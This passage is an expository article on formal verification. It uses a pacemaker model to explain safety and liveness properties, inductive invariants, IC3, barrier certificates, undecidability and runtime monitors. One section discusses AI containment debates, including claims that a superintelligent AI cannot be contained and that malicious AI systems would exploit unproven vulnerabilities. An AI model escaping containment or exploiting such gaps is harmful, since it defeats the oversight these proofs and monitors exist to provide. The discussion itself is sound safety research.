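| Requirement | Class | Rescue: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 0), … | Late pulse: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1), … |
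| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a first miss, a pulse eventually becomes pending | liveness | true | true |
| After a first miss, a pulse is pending within two ticks | safety | true | true |
| After a first miss, a pulse is pending within one tick | safety | true | false |
| The patient never dies | safety | true | false |

The one-tick deadline guarantees survival in this model. The patient dies only if c goes through 1, 2 and 3 at three successive ticks. The deadline requires a pending pulse at the first or second of these ticks, and a pending pulse always resets c to 0 at the next tick, so c cannot reach 3. A two-tick deadline does not guarantee survival, as the late pulse shows.

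Conversely, any pacemaker that guarantees G (c < 3) must command a pulse every time it reaches (1, 0). The heart can miss whenever no pulse is pending, so if the pacemaker ever failed to command one there, the heart could miss twice more and the patient would die. Although G (c < 3) doesn't mention pulses, in this model it requires the pacemaker to send them on time.

"Nobody dies" is still a safety property, although the objection is right that survival depends on good things happening. Each of those things has a deadline, which is the point at which someone would die without it. A requirement that something happen before a deadline is a safety property because it forbids any state in which the deadline has passed and the thing has not happened.

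### Why a deadline changes the class

The requirement that a program eventually terminate is a liveness property, but Lamport notes that "it terminates in less than a billion years" is a safety property, because the first billion years of a run are enough to refute it. The same is true of any finite deadline. In topological terms, F≤k φ is a closed set for each k, but F φ is the union of these sets over all k, and a union of infinitely many closed sets need not be closed. An execution in which φ never holds violates each F≤k φ at step k, but there is no step by which it has violated all of them.

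In a finite model, "eventually" often implies a deadline even when none is stated. Suppose a system has n states, any path through its transitions counts as an execution, and every execution reaches a state where φ holds. Then every execution reaches one within n − 1 steps. If one took longer, its first n states would all lack φ. Fewer than n states lack φ, so at least one would appear twice. The system could then repeat the loop between the two appearances forever without reaching φ, which contradicts the assumption. The deadline may still be far too late to save anyone. For example, a pacemaker that waits until (2, 0) to command a pulse always acts within two ticks of the first miss, but its patient can still die.

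Verifiers use such limits to replace liveness properties with safety properties, which many tools handle more easily. *A case study on parametric verification of failure detectors* (2021) examines a component that decides which processes have crashed based on the time since it last heard from them. One requirement is that a working process eventually suspects a crashed one permanently. This is a liveness property, but the wait is bounded in the system under study, so the verifiers could replace it with a safety property requiring the suspicion to hold whenever a certain variable has a particular value.

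*Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) proposes a method, also based on deadlines, for generating a controller from its requirements. The requirements must be in a fragment of temporal logic that expresses only safety properties, but engineers can still use operators with a time limit to require that something happens.

Lamport defends the use of liveness properties without deadlines. *Revisiting Liveness Properties in the Context of Secure Systems* (Gärtner, 2002) quotes him as calling liveness "always an approximation to the property we really care about". A proof that a program eventually terminates rules out infinite loops without requiring detailed assumptions about speed. In his lesson, Lamport adds that exactly when a timeout occurs, such as one used to recover from a lost message, generally affects performance and not correctness.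 Leaving out deadlines is sensible for most software but not for a pacemaker, because the patient's survival depends on exactly when the pulse occurs.

### Time must keep advancing

In the pacemaker model every step takes one tick, so the deadline is certain to arrive. Lamport warns that a step in an execution need not represent any advance of time. Many models instead store the time in a variable t, which some steps increase and others leave alone. There are then two ways to state the requirement that a pulse become pending within one second of the start:

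- **Never late:** the system never reaches a state with t > 1 unless a pulse has become pending by t = 1.
- **On time:** in some state with t ≤ 1, a pulse is pending.

"Never late" and "on time" differ for an execution in which t takes the values 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, through infinitely many steps without reaching 1, and no pulse ever comes. Verification theorists call such an execution Zeno, after the philosopher's paradoxes of motion. It is never late, because the deadline never arrives, but it isn't on time either. No finite prefix shows that it fails to be on time, since a pulse could still come at the next step, before t reaches 1, so "on time" is not a safety property, although "never late" is.

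If t never runs backwards and eventually passes every value, the two requirements agree. The deadline then arrives in every execution, so an execution without a pulse has a finite prefix that ends with t > 1. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) remarks that the standard classification does not fit real-time requirements well, because the progress of time shifts them towards safety, and therefore defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. One way to do this is to call P a safety property relative to a condition C if every sequence that meets C but violates P has a finite prefix that cannot be extended to a sequence that satisfies both C and P. By this definition, "on time" is a safety property relative to the progress of time.

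The same definition applies to death. "Alive infinitely often" is a safety property relative to the condition that the dead stay dead, because once a patient dies, the patient is never alive again in any continuation that meets this condition.

The progress of time is itself a liveness property, because any finite prefix can be extended so that t eventually passes every value. Classifying deadlines as safety properties can therefore depend on a liveness assumption. This assumption holds in the real world, where no pacemaker can stop time, but an engineer can accidentally violate it in a model. If the model lets t stop just before the deadline, a pacemaker that never sends a pulse satisfies "never late", so proving that requirement doesn't show that the patient will receive a pulse.

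### The system that does nothing

A system that does nothing satisfies some safety properties but not all of them. Lamport gives the example of mutual exclusion, which holds trivially if no process ever enters its critical section. Wayne (2020), in the newsletter *Computer Things*, makes the common claim that a system satisfies all safety properties if it just sits there. But the same article lists "respond within 100ms" as a safety property, and an idle system violates that 100 milliseconds after its first request.

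The general claim is false because "doing nothing" applies only to the system, and the environment can still change. In Lamport's example, only the processes can bring about the bad state, so it never occurs if they do nothing. In the patient's model, the heart can miss beats whatever the pacemaker does, so the patient can die while the pacemaker is idle. An idle system satisfies "nobody dies" exactly when no fatal state is reachable while the system does nothing.

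If an idle system satisfies a safety requirement, engineers also have to add a liveness requirement. Gärtner looks for a definition of a system that withstands denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a service with messages so that its users cannot reach it. The first definition requires only that the system keep its safety properties under attack. Gärtner finds this too weak, because a system that does nothing would qualify, and adds the liveness properties that the system can satisfy without help from other processes. Similarly, a railway on which no train ever moves has no collisions, so its engineers also need to require that passengers arrive. The pacemaker needs no such addition, because G (c < 3) already rules out idleness.

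### Fail-safe and fail-operational designs

The same distinction matters when a component fails, because a failed component often does nothing. A fail-safe design responds to a fault by moving the system into a state where it can remain without harm, while a fail-operational design keeps the essential function running.

A train can usually be fail-safe because it can stop. On many trains, a loss of pressure in the brake pipe applies the brakes, so a leak or a broken pipe stops the train. It can then stay there if that stretch of track is protected. A burning train, however, should not stop in a tunnel. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state, so someone or something has to keep controlling it until it lands. A pacemaker must also keep working if its patient depends on it. In the model, no state with the pacemaker switched off is safe for the patient.

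Gärtner classifies faults by the kind of property they directly endanger. Cosmic rays that corrupt a spacecraft's memory can violate a safety property, while a process that silently crashes mainly endangers liveness, because it no longer does what it eventually should. Gärtner adds that safety is usually trivial to maintain if crashes are the only possible faults. This holds for a system that can shut down in a safe state, a step Gärtner mentions as a last resort against an attack. But if the pacemaker silently crashes, the heart can miss three beats in a row, which violates G (c < 3).

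A backup pacemaker could help only if it acts early enough. Suppose it monitors the main pacemaker and takes over if an expected pulse is missing. At (1, 0) the main pacemaker should command a pulse but has failed. If the heart misses again, the backup first detects at (2, 0) that no pulse is pending, which is too late to be sure of saving the patient. In this model the backup must command its own pulse at (1, 0), without checking whether the main pacemaker has done so. Even then both devices could fail, so a proof of G (c < 3) has to assume that at least one of them keeps working. Gärtner notes that models with crashes usually make a similar assumption by limiting how many processes may crash.

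Detecting a missed deadline is therefore more useful on a train than in a pacemaker. Gärtner describes a model by Cristian and Fetzer in which messages can take any length of time but every process has a reasonably accurate clock. A process can detect a late reply but cannot prevent one. In the local network that Cristian and Fetzer measured, unstable periods lasted about 340 milliseconds on average and were about 218 seconds apart. A train can brake when it detects that its signal is late. Detecting a late pulse at (2, 0) may be too late to help a pacemaker patient.

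### When failures change the class

In *Revisiting Safety and Liveness in the Context of Failures*, Charron-Bost, Toueg and Basu (2000) observe that some requirements commonly taken for safety properties are actually liveness properties when failures are possible. They find this counterintuitive and propose refined definitions that avoid this result.

A question on lecture slides by Kuznetsov (2017), in *Concurrent systems*, shows how this can happen. Several processes each have to decide on a value. "No two processes decide differently" is a safety property, because a violation is visible as soon as the second of two different decisions is made. Kuznetsov also asks students to classify "no two correct processes decide differently", where a correct process takes infinitely many steps and so never crashes. If two processes decide differently and one of them later crashes, that process was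 never correct in this sense, so their disagreement doesn't violate the requirement. Every finite prefix therefore has a continuation that satisfies the requirement, which makes it a liveness property.

The same thing can happen to a requirement about deaths. Suppose a manufacturer promises that no patient with a correct pacemaker dies, where a correct pacemaker is one that never breaks down. If a patient dies while the pacemaker is working perfectly, the promise is not yet broken, because the pacemaker might break down later, and then it was never a correct one. As worded, the promise is a liveness property because no finite record of deaths could refute it.

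The remedy is to make the exception refer only to the past. "No patient dies unless the pacemaker has already broken down" is a safety property, because an observer can tell at the moment of death whether the pacemaker has broken down. Gärtner's statement that safety properties make sense without change when faults occur is true of requirements like this one and "no two processes decide differently", but not of requirements that exempt a component because of what happens to it later.

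In some systems it is hard to avoid referring to the future. *The Low Latency Fault Tolerance System* (2010) describes a system that runs several copies of a program, one of which is the primary. If the network splits, each part may continue with its own primary, so the history branches. When the network recovers, the system keeps one branch and ends the others. During the split, nobody can tell which branch will survive, even with complete knowledge of every process. The designers therefore state one of their safety requirements as "at most one infinite sequence" of successive groups with a primary. By Alpern and Schneider's definition this is a liveness property, because after any finite prefix with two competing branches, one of them can still end.

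## How can it be proved that a fatal state is never reached?

Since "nobody dies" is an invariant, proving it means showing that no execution reaches a fatal state. For the patient with the pacemaker, this depends on when the pacemaker acts. Suppose its engineer adopts the following rule: when c = 1 and no pulse is pending, command a pulse, and otherwise command nothing. The rule removes nine of the model's twenty transitions and leaves these eleven:

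| State (c, p) | Possible next states under the rule |
| --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1), (2, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (0, 0), (3, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The patient can still die from (2, 0), where the heart has missed twice and no pulse is on its way. A proof of G (c < 3) therefore has to show that the system never reaches (2, 0).

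### Visiting every reachable state

The most direct method is graph search. It starts at (0, 0), which leads to itself and to (1, 0). From (1, 0) the system can go to (0, 1) or (2, 1), and both of those lead only to (0, 0), which the search has already visited. The search ends with four states, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), and c is below 3 in all of them. This is a complete proof for the model, because no execution can reach any other state.

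Some systems have too many states for graph search. Each additional true-or-false variable can double the number of states, which verification theorists call the state explosion problem. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits, so no computer could list them all.

Modern model checkers avoid listing states by describing sets of them with formulas. They rely on SAT solvers, programs that take a formula over true-or-false variables and either find values that make it true or show that none exist. In bounded model checking, for example, the formula describes a path of at most k steps from an initial state to a fatal one. Any values the solver finds give a counterexample. If there are none, the system is safe for k steps, but a fatal state could still be k + 1 steps away.

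### Inductive invariants

An invariance argument can prove that a fatal state is never reached. It uses an inductive invariant, a condition I that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If no fatal state satisfies I, no execution of any length can reach one. The verifier only has to examine single steps rather than whole executions.

The obvious candidate for the pacemaker, "c < 3", is true in every reachable state but is not inductive. The state (2, 0) satisfies it, and the next state may be (3, 0), where the patient is dead. The system never reaches (2, 0) under the engineer's rule. A failed check of this kind therefore does not show that the patient can die, because the condition may just be too weak to exclude unreachable states like (2, 0).

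The remedy is to add what is missing. Let I be the condition

c < 3, and if c = 2 then p = 1

Five states satisfy it: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The initial state is one of them. Seven transitions start from these five states:

- (0, 0) leads to (0, 0) and (1, 0), where c is below 2.
- (1, 0) leads to (0, 1), where c is 0, and to (2, 1), where c is 2 but a pulse is pending.
- (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) each lead only to (0, 0).

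All seven end in a state that satisfies I, so I is an inductive invariant and the patient never dies in this model. One of the five states, (1, 1), is unreachable under the rule, but an inductive invariant may include unreachable states as long as none of them leads to a fatal one. This often makes an invariant much shorter to write than the exact set of reachable states.

Rival proves that, for safety properties, the method is sound (an invariance proof is never wrong) and complete (a suitable invariant exists whenever the system has the property). For a condition such as c < 3, the set of reachable states is always one such invariant. But Rival warns that proofs can still be difficult, because that set may be very hard to express. The practical problem is to find an invariant simple enough to write down and check.

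### k-induction and IC3

Two widely used algorithms automate much of this search. The simpler one, k-induction, checks that the first k states of every execution are non-fatal, and that any k successive non-fatal states can only be followed by another non-fatal state. With k = 1 this is ordinary induction on "c < 3", which fails because a fatal state can follow (2, 0). With k = 2 the proof succeeds without an extra condition about pending pulses, because the patient could die at the third state of a sequence only if the second were (2, 0), and no transition leads into (2, 0).

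A larger k does not always help. Suppose the model also allowed the system to stay in (2, 0) for any number of ticks. The sequence (2, 0), (2, 0), …, (2, 0), (3, 0) would then make the check fail for every k, even though (2, 0) is still unreachable. Requiring all the states in the sequence to be different removes this problem and makes the method complete for finite systems, although k may have to be very large.

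IC3, also called property-directed reachability, builds an inductive invariant piece by piece. It works as follows:

1. Keep a series of conditions F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ describes the initial states, and each later Fᵢ holds in every state that the system can reach within i steps. None of them includes a fatal state.
2. Look for a state s that satisfies the last condition in the series and is one step away from a fatal state.
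3. Check whether any state that satisfies the previous condition leads to s. If none does, exclude s. If one does, ask the same question about that state, one level further back. A chain that gets all the way back to an initial state is a counterexample.
4. When no such s remains, add another condition to the series, and carry over every exclusion that still holds one step later. If two neighbouring conditions turn out to be the same, that condition is an inductive invariant.

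For the pacemaker, F₀ is the single state (0, 0), and F₁ begins as "c < 3". The algorithm finds that (2, 0) satisfies F₁ and is one step from a fatal state. Since (0, 0) doesn't lead to (2, 0), it excludes (2, 0) from F₁. It then adds F₂, which also excludes (2, 0) because no state in F₁ leads to it. F₁ and F₂ are now the same condition, "c < 3 and the state is not (2, 0)". This condition is equivalent to the invariant I, and the algorithm found it without an engineer's help.

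A large system has too many states to exclude one at a time, so IC3 tries to extend each exclusion to as many states as it can justify. Much of the research on IC3 is about how to do this well.

### Barrier certificates for continuous systems

Many dangerous quantities, such as the temperature of a reactor or the concentration of a drug in the blood, change continuously. A model of such a system has infinitely many states and no "next" state, so it gives the rate at which the state x changes, usually as a differential equation dx/dt = f(x).

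A barrier certificate plays the part of an inductive invariant here. It is a smooth function B that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 in every initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 in every fatal state.
3. ∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 in every state.

The expression in the third condition is the rate at which B changes as the system moves, so the condition means that B never increases. Every execution starts with B at or below 0, so it never enters a fatal state, where B is positive.

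For example, suppose a pump delivers a drug at 2 units an hour and the body removes it at a rate equal to the current concentration x. Then dx/dt = 2 − x. The concentration starts somewhere between 0 and 3, and 5 or more is fatal. (These numbers are invented.) The function B(x) = (x − 2)² − 4 meets all three conditions. Between 0 and 3 it is at most 0, and from 5 upwards it is at least 5. Its rate of change is 2(x − 2)(2 − x) = −2(x − 2)², which is never positive. The proof doesn't require solving the differential equation, which helps because most nonlinear differential equations have no solution that can be written as a formula.

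Suppose the pump is erratic and delivers anything from 1 to 3 units an hour. At x = 2.5 with the pump at 3, the concentration rises and so does B, so the third condition fails. But a weaker version is enough, in which B must be strictly decreasing only where it equals 0, because a continuous quantity cannot become positive without passing through 0. B is 0 at x = 0 and x = 4. At any rate the pump can deliver, the concentration rises at 0 and falls at 4, so B decreases at both points and the patient is still safe.

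To find a barrier certificate, engineers usually fix its form, such as a polynomial of a certain degree, and use an optimisation program to search for the coefficients. If the program finds none, the system may still be safe, since a certificate of another form might exist.

### Proving that something eventually happens

A liveness proof also needs a decreasing quantity, called a ranking function in termination proofs. A similar function proves GF (c = 0), the requirement that the heart beats infinitely often. While c is 1 or 2, the rank is 3 − c. Under the engineer's rule, each step from such a state either brings a beat or lowers the rank. State (1, 0) has rank 2 and leads to a beat or to (2, 1), which has rank 1 and always leads to a beat. This argument works only because the invariant I rules out (2, 0). From (2, 0), the rank could fall to 0 at (3, 0), where the patient is dead and no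 beat ever comes.

To refute a liveness property, a tool has to present an infinite execution in finite form. In a finite system it can always use a lasso, a path from the initial state to a loop that the system can repeat forever. Without a pacemaker, GF (c = 0) fails on a lasso that runs through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) and then loops at (3, 0).

*Circuit-Based Program Verification* (Chien, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a finite counterexample and a lasso for one small program. The program starts with a = 1 and an arbitrary whole number b. As long as a ≤ b, it assigns a new arbitrary value to a and replaces b with the remainder when b + 1 is divided by 3. If a + b then equals 5, it reports an error.

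- **The program can report an error.** If b starts at the largest value the computer can store, adding 1 wraps it round to 0. With a = 5, the sum is 5. The path ends there.
- **The program can run forever.** If b starts at 1, the pair (a, b) can go from (1, 1) to (1, 2), then to (0, 0), and then back to (1, 1). Nothing stops it from repeating this loop.

Many hardware model checkers can search only for a reachable bad state, so Chien and colleagues use a standard reduction that turns the search for a loop into a search for a bad state. They add a second copy of every variable and a switch that can be thrown at any step. Throwing the switch saves the current values in the copy, which then stays fixed. A state is bad if the variables match the copy again at a later step and the program has not finished. If the model checker can reach a bad state, the program can loop forever. If it can't, every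 execution terminates, because an endless execution of a finite system must eventually repeat a state.

This last step fails for infinite systems. A program that counts upwards with no limit on the size of its numbers never terminates, but it also never repeats a state. The reduction also makes finite systems larger, because the copy doubles the number of variables and can square the number of states. Performance can also depend heavily on which variables are compared. Chien and colleagues had added counters to their programs for bookkeeping, and a state with a rising counter doesn't recur until the counter overflows. When they left the counters out of the comparison, the number of termination tasks one tool solved rose from 392 to 1,014.

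### What the tools can solve now

Annual competitions give the best public evidence of what these methods can do. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, report on 330 circuits, each with a safety property, chosen after the organisers removed those that every entrant solved within ten seconds. Each tool had one hour per circuit on a 16-core machine. The winner, rIC3, which is built around IC3, solved 274 (83%), proving 175 safe and finding counterexamples for 99. Circuits with arrays, which represent memories, were harder. The best tool on these, Pono, solved 165 of 310.

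In the liveness track, nuXmv solved 220 of 264 tasks, also 83%. The tasks dated from 2017 and nuXmv was the only competitive entrant, so the equal percentages don't show that liveness is as easy as safety.

A tool that reports "safe" could contain an error, so the organisers required evidence. For an unsafe circuit, the evidence is a counterexample that anyone can replay. For a safe one, it is a certificate, which is another circuit that simulates the original and has an inductive property. A separate program checks the certificate with SAT solvers, as Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025) explain in their report on the competition. In the bit-level tracks, 9 of the 992 safety certificates and 23 of the 833 counterexamples were wrong. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that checking certificates took only a fraction of the total verification time in the previous competition.

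Software verifiers have their own competition. Its latest edition, described in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), had 36,402 tasks in the programming language C. Five of the six properties it covered are safety properties, such as the absence of invalid memory accesses, and the sixth is termination. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so guessing "correct" raises a tool's score on average only if the guess is right more than 16/17 of the time.

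Chien and colleagues ran six leading tools on 14,208 of the tasks, in which a tool must determine whether a program can reach an error. They left out recursive programs and programs with several threads. The most successful tool, ESBMC, solved 9,631 tasks, or 68%, and at least one of the six solved 12,024, or 85%. They also ran five of the tools on 1,993 termination tasks. The best tool solved 1,467, and all five together solved 1,772. Across both experiments, the tools gave almost 48,000 correct answers and four wrong ones.

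The success rate depends heavily on the kind of program:

| Kind of program | Tasks | Solved by at least one of six tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs with arrays | 440 | 42% |
| Floating-point arithmetic | 1,400 | 44% |
| Hardware designs translated into C | 1,224 | 67% |
| Reactive systems (event, condition, action) | 1,263 | 76% |
| Dynamically allocated memory | 237 | 95% |
| Product lines | 597 | 100% |

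ESBMC's total of 68% is also high largely because it solved 94% of one family of 6,789 similar tasks. It solved 44% of all the other tasks, while the tool CPAchecker solved 50%. SV-COMP (2026), which gives each kind of program equal weight in its scores, officially ranks CPAchecker first for this type of property.

A task's difficulty doesn't depend only on its size. Chien and colleagues translated a sample of 1,167 of these programs into circuits and ran an implementation of property-directed reachability on them. In one configuration, it solved 696 and failed to solve the other 471 within the limits. Among the 647 that it solved in every configuration, the median circuit had almost 10,000 gates, yet the median running time in the configuration that solved 696 was about half a second.

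Verification of continuous systems is at an earlier stage. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers six tools that were tested on only seven benchmark problems with nonlinear dynamics, two of which combined continuous change with discrete steps. The organisers did not rank the tools.

### No method works for every program

More computing power cannot always settle whether a program ever reaches a fatal state. If programs can use unlimited memory, the question is undecidable, which means no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, and a similar argument works for fatal states.

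Suppose a checker could take the code of any program and always answer correctly either "it reaches a fatal state" or "it never does". Then somebody could write a program D that runs the checker on D's own code and does the opposite. If the answer is "it never does", D enters a fatal state. If the answer is "it reaches a fatal state", D stops without entering one. Either answer is wrong, so no such checker exists.

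A search through longer and longer paths will eventually find a fatal state if one is reachable. If none is, the search may go on forever, and nobody watching it can tell whether it is about to find one.

A real checker may give no answer. Suppose D also does no harm in that case. Then a checker that never makes a false claim must give no answer about D, so D is harmless. Anyone who trusts the checker can work out that D is harmless, but the checker cannot give that answer. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves results of this kind for program verification, planning and graph reachability. It concludes that if an AI system never makes false claims and people assume that it never does, it must fail at some tasks that a human can solve. The paper notes that its definitions are strict and that people may rely on looser ones in practice.

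Undecidability limits engineering less than it may seem to. Computer scientists had used Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to almost any question about what programs do, to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, replies that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Every real computer also has finite memory, so a search of its states would end in principle, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is too many to search in practice.

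### A harmless machine without a proof

Undecidability means that no single method works for all programs, but it leaves open whether every safe program has its own proof. For any fixed set of axioms, there are safe programs that can't be proved safe from those axioms.

Let T be a theory, meaning a list of axioms, such as the usual ones for arithmetic or set theory. T is inconsistent if a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, follows from its axioms. Suppose a machine M checks every finite string of symbols in turn to see whether it is a valid proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of T. If it is, M does something fatal. If not, M moves on to the next string.

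M is harmless exactly if T is consistent. "M never acts" is a safety property, since any violation would happen at a definite step. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. T can prove "if M never acts, T is consistent" because this follows from how M works. If T could also prove that M never acts, it could prove its own consistency. So if T is consistent and meets these conditions, M is harmless but T cannot prove it.

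This doesn't contradict Rival's result that an invariant always exists. The condition "M has not acted" is an inductive invariant, because no string is a proof of 0 = 1 from T. T can prove this for each particular string, but it cannot prove the general statement about all strings, so it cannot prove that every step preserves the invariant.

If we add "T is consistent" to the axioms, we can immediately prove that M is harmless. But the same construction applied to the larger theory produces another machine that the larger theory cannot prove harmless.

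### Does Gödel's completeness theorem guarantee a proof?

M is a counterexample to a claim that Steve Omohundro made in the debate about AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful AI systems and the infrastructure around them should come with machine-checkable proofs of safety. The forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that no technology people use in the physical world today has such proofs. In a 2024 comment defending the proposal, Omohundro wrote that by Gödel's completeness theorem "there is a formal proof of any safety property which actually holds" for a system.

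The completeness theorem states that any sentence true in every structure that satisfies the axioms has a proof from those axioms. A safety property that "actually holds" is true of one structure, the real system with its steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. If T is consistent, other structures also satisfy its axioms, and these contain additional "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In some of them, M acts at a step numbered with one of the additional numbers. No real run of M reaches such a step, but "M never acts" is still false in those structures, so the completeness theorem does not guarantee a proof of it.

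Tegmark and Omohundro also write that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems will very probably find the vulnerabilities and exploit them. This does not follow from the lack of a proof alone, since M has no vulnerability even though its safety cannot be proved in T.

Omohundro's conclusion is correct for a system with finitely many states, but for a different reason. A list of the reachable states, with a check of every transition, is a proof. Even M would have such a proof if it had to stop when its memory was full, because T can verify a finite run from beginning to end. The proof might be too long for anyone to write down.

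In other comments, Omohundro gives a better defence that does not depend on Gödel. He argues that formal methods can't guarantee every safety property someone might want, so engineers should choose designs that admit proofs. For example, if nobody can predict how long a search will take, they can give it a time limit and a safe fallback. A limit also makes M easy to verify, because if M may examine only a million strings, a computer can check them all beforehand. Omohundro adds that a programmer who has good reasons to think some code is correct should be able to formalise them, since formal proofs tend to be only four to ten times as long as informal ones. This is plausible for code that somebody designed with an argument for its correctness in mind, but M shows why it can't be true of every program that happens to be safe.

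When a proof depends on an unproven claim, Omohundro suggests adding that claim as an axiom. Cryptographers already do this when they assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. He concedes that if such an axiom is false, every guarantee that depends on it may fail.

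## Can a fatal step be prevented while the system runs?

Sometimes engineers cannot prove in advance that a system will never reach a fatal state, because the system is too complex for verification tools or its manufacturer keeps the design secret. They can instead add a component that monitors the system while it runs and intervenes when necessary. This component can prevent a death only if it intervenes while a safe action is still available, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

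The simplest such component is a monitor, which observes an execution state by state without intervening. It can detect every violation of a safety property, because each violation appears in a finite prefix of the execution. For G (c < 3), the monitor only has to compare c with 3 at each tick. It needs no model of the heart, and it checks one execution rather than all of them, so it also works on systems far too large for a model checker.

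However, this monitor raises the alarm at c = 3, when the patient is already dead and can't be revived. Late detection is good enough for some safety properties. For example, if a program corrupts a file, an operator can respond to the alarm by restoring the file from a backup.

### Which states are already lost?

Verification theorists use a safety game to find out how early an intervention must come. In this game, a controller tries to keep the system out of fatal states whatever the environment does. In the patient's model, the controller is the pacemaker and the environment is the heart. A strategy is a rule that fixes the controller's action in every state. The winning region is the set of states from which some strategy keeps the system out of fatal states forever, whatever the environment does. From any other state, no strategy can guarantee this. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement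 Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a "safe state" in essentially the same way. The game treats the heart as an opponent because a guarantee has to cover everything that the model allows.

A computer can find the lost states by working backwards:

1. Start with the set of fatal states.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the controller does, the environment can respond in a way that leads into the set.
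3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. The states outside the set are the winning region.

In symbols, L₀ is the set of fatal states and

Lᵢ₊₁ = Lᵢ ∪ {s : ∀a ∃e: next(s, a, e) ∈ Lᵢ}

where a is an action of the controller, e is a response of the environment, and next(s, a, e) is the state that follows. Every round but the last adds at least one state, so the procedure ends if there are finitely many. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, note that standard algorithms solve such games in time proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions.

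For the patient's model, the computation looks like this:

| State (c, p) | Next state without a command | Next state with a command | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) or (1, 0) | (0, 1) or (1, 1) | winning |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | winning |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) or (2, 0) | (0, 1) or (2, 1) | winning, but only with a command |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | winning |
| (2, 0) | (0, 0) or (3, 0) | (0, 1) or (3, 1) | lost |
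| (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | winning |

The first round adds (2, 0), because a miss there is fatal whether or not the pacemaker commands a pulse. The second round adds any state in which both choices can lead to (2, 0) or to a death. The only candidate is (1, 0), but it can lead to (2, 0) only if the pacemaker commands nothing, so the round adds no state and the computation ends. The patient is still alive in (2, 0) and may survive, but no pacemaker can guarantee it any more. The pacemaker therefore has to command a pulse at (1, 0), but in the other four winning states it can make either choice.

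The five winning states are exactly those that satisfy the inductive invariant I, which was used to prove one pacemaker rule safe. Solving the game finds this set without starting from a rule, and shows that the set cannot be made larger, because every state outside it is losing. The winning region is an inductive invariant for any controller that stays inside it.

Robotics has a similar concept, the inevitable collision state, which Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama defined as a state from which the robot will eventually collide with something whatever it does. Suppose a car is heading for a cliff at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the edge is 24 metres away and the car cannot steer around it, the car is lost, although it is still on solid ground and its instruments may read normal. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning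 via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues also use a car and a cliff to explain why a controller has to plan ahead. The two concepts differ when the environment is unpredictable, because a collision is certain from an inevitable collision state, whereas from a lost state of a safety game the controller just cannot rule out the fatal outcome.

### A monitor that can only halt

Many security mechanisms, including firewalls and the access controls of operating systems, stop a program that is about to take a forbidden step. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which requirements such a monitor can enforce. The monitor sees the steps that the program has taken so far and the one it is about to take, but it knows nothing about later steps or about other executions. This has three consequences:

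- The requirement must judge each execution on its own, because the monitor sees only one.
- If a prefix violates the requirement, every continuation must violate it too. The monitor has to stop the program before it completes an unacceptable prefix, since the program might end there, and so it can't wait for a later step to put things right.
- Every violation must show after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to act at some step.

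Only safety properties meet all three conditions. For example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except delivering the goods, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller could stop acting.

Schneider adds that a halting monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot enforce "nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource", because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, halting works, because a halted program takes no more steps.

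Halting a system does not guarantee that a patient stays alive, just as it does not guarantee that the limit in seconds is met. Suppose the pacemaker's software is about to let (1, 0) pass without commanding a pulse. A monitor that has the winning region can detect the mistake in time, but if it can only halt the pacemaker, the heart can still miss twice more and the patient dies. With life support, halting is itself the fatal step, as when a ventilator is switched off for a patient who cannot breathe unaided. A halting monitor can enforce "nobody dies" only if the system can be stopped without harm, as in a fail-safe design.

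Schneider saw no obstacle to using such monitors in safety-critical systems, whose requirements are mostly safety properties. That is reasonable for a train, but his own clock example shows why it fails for a pacemaker. Basin et al. (2012) refined his analysis by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can prevent a command to send a pulse, but it can only observe a missed heartbeat or the passing of a tick.

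### Monitors that change actions

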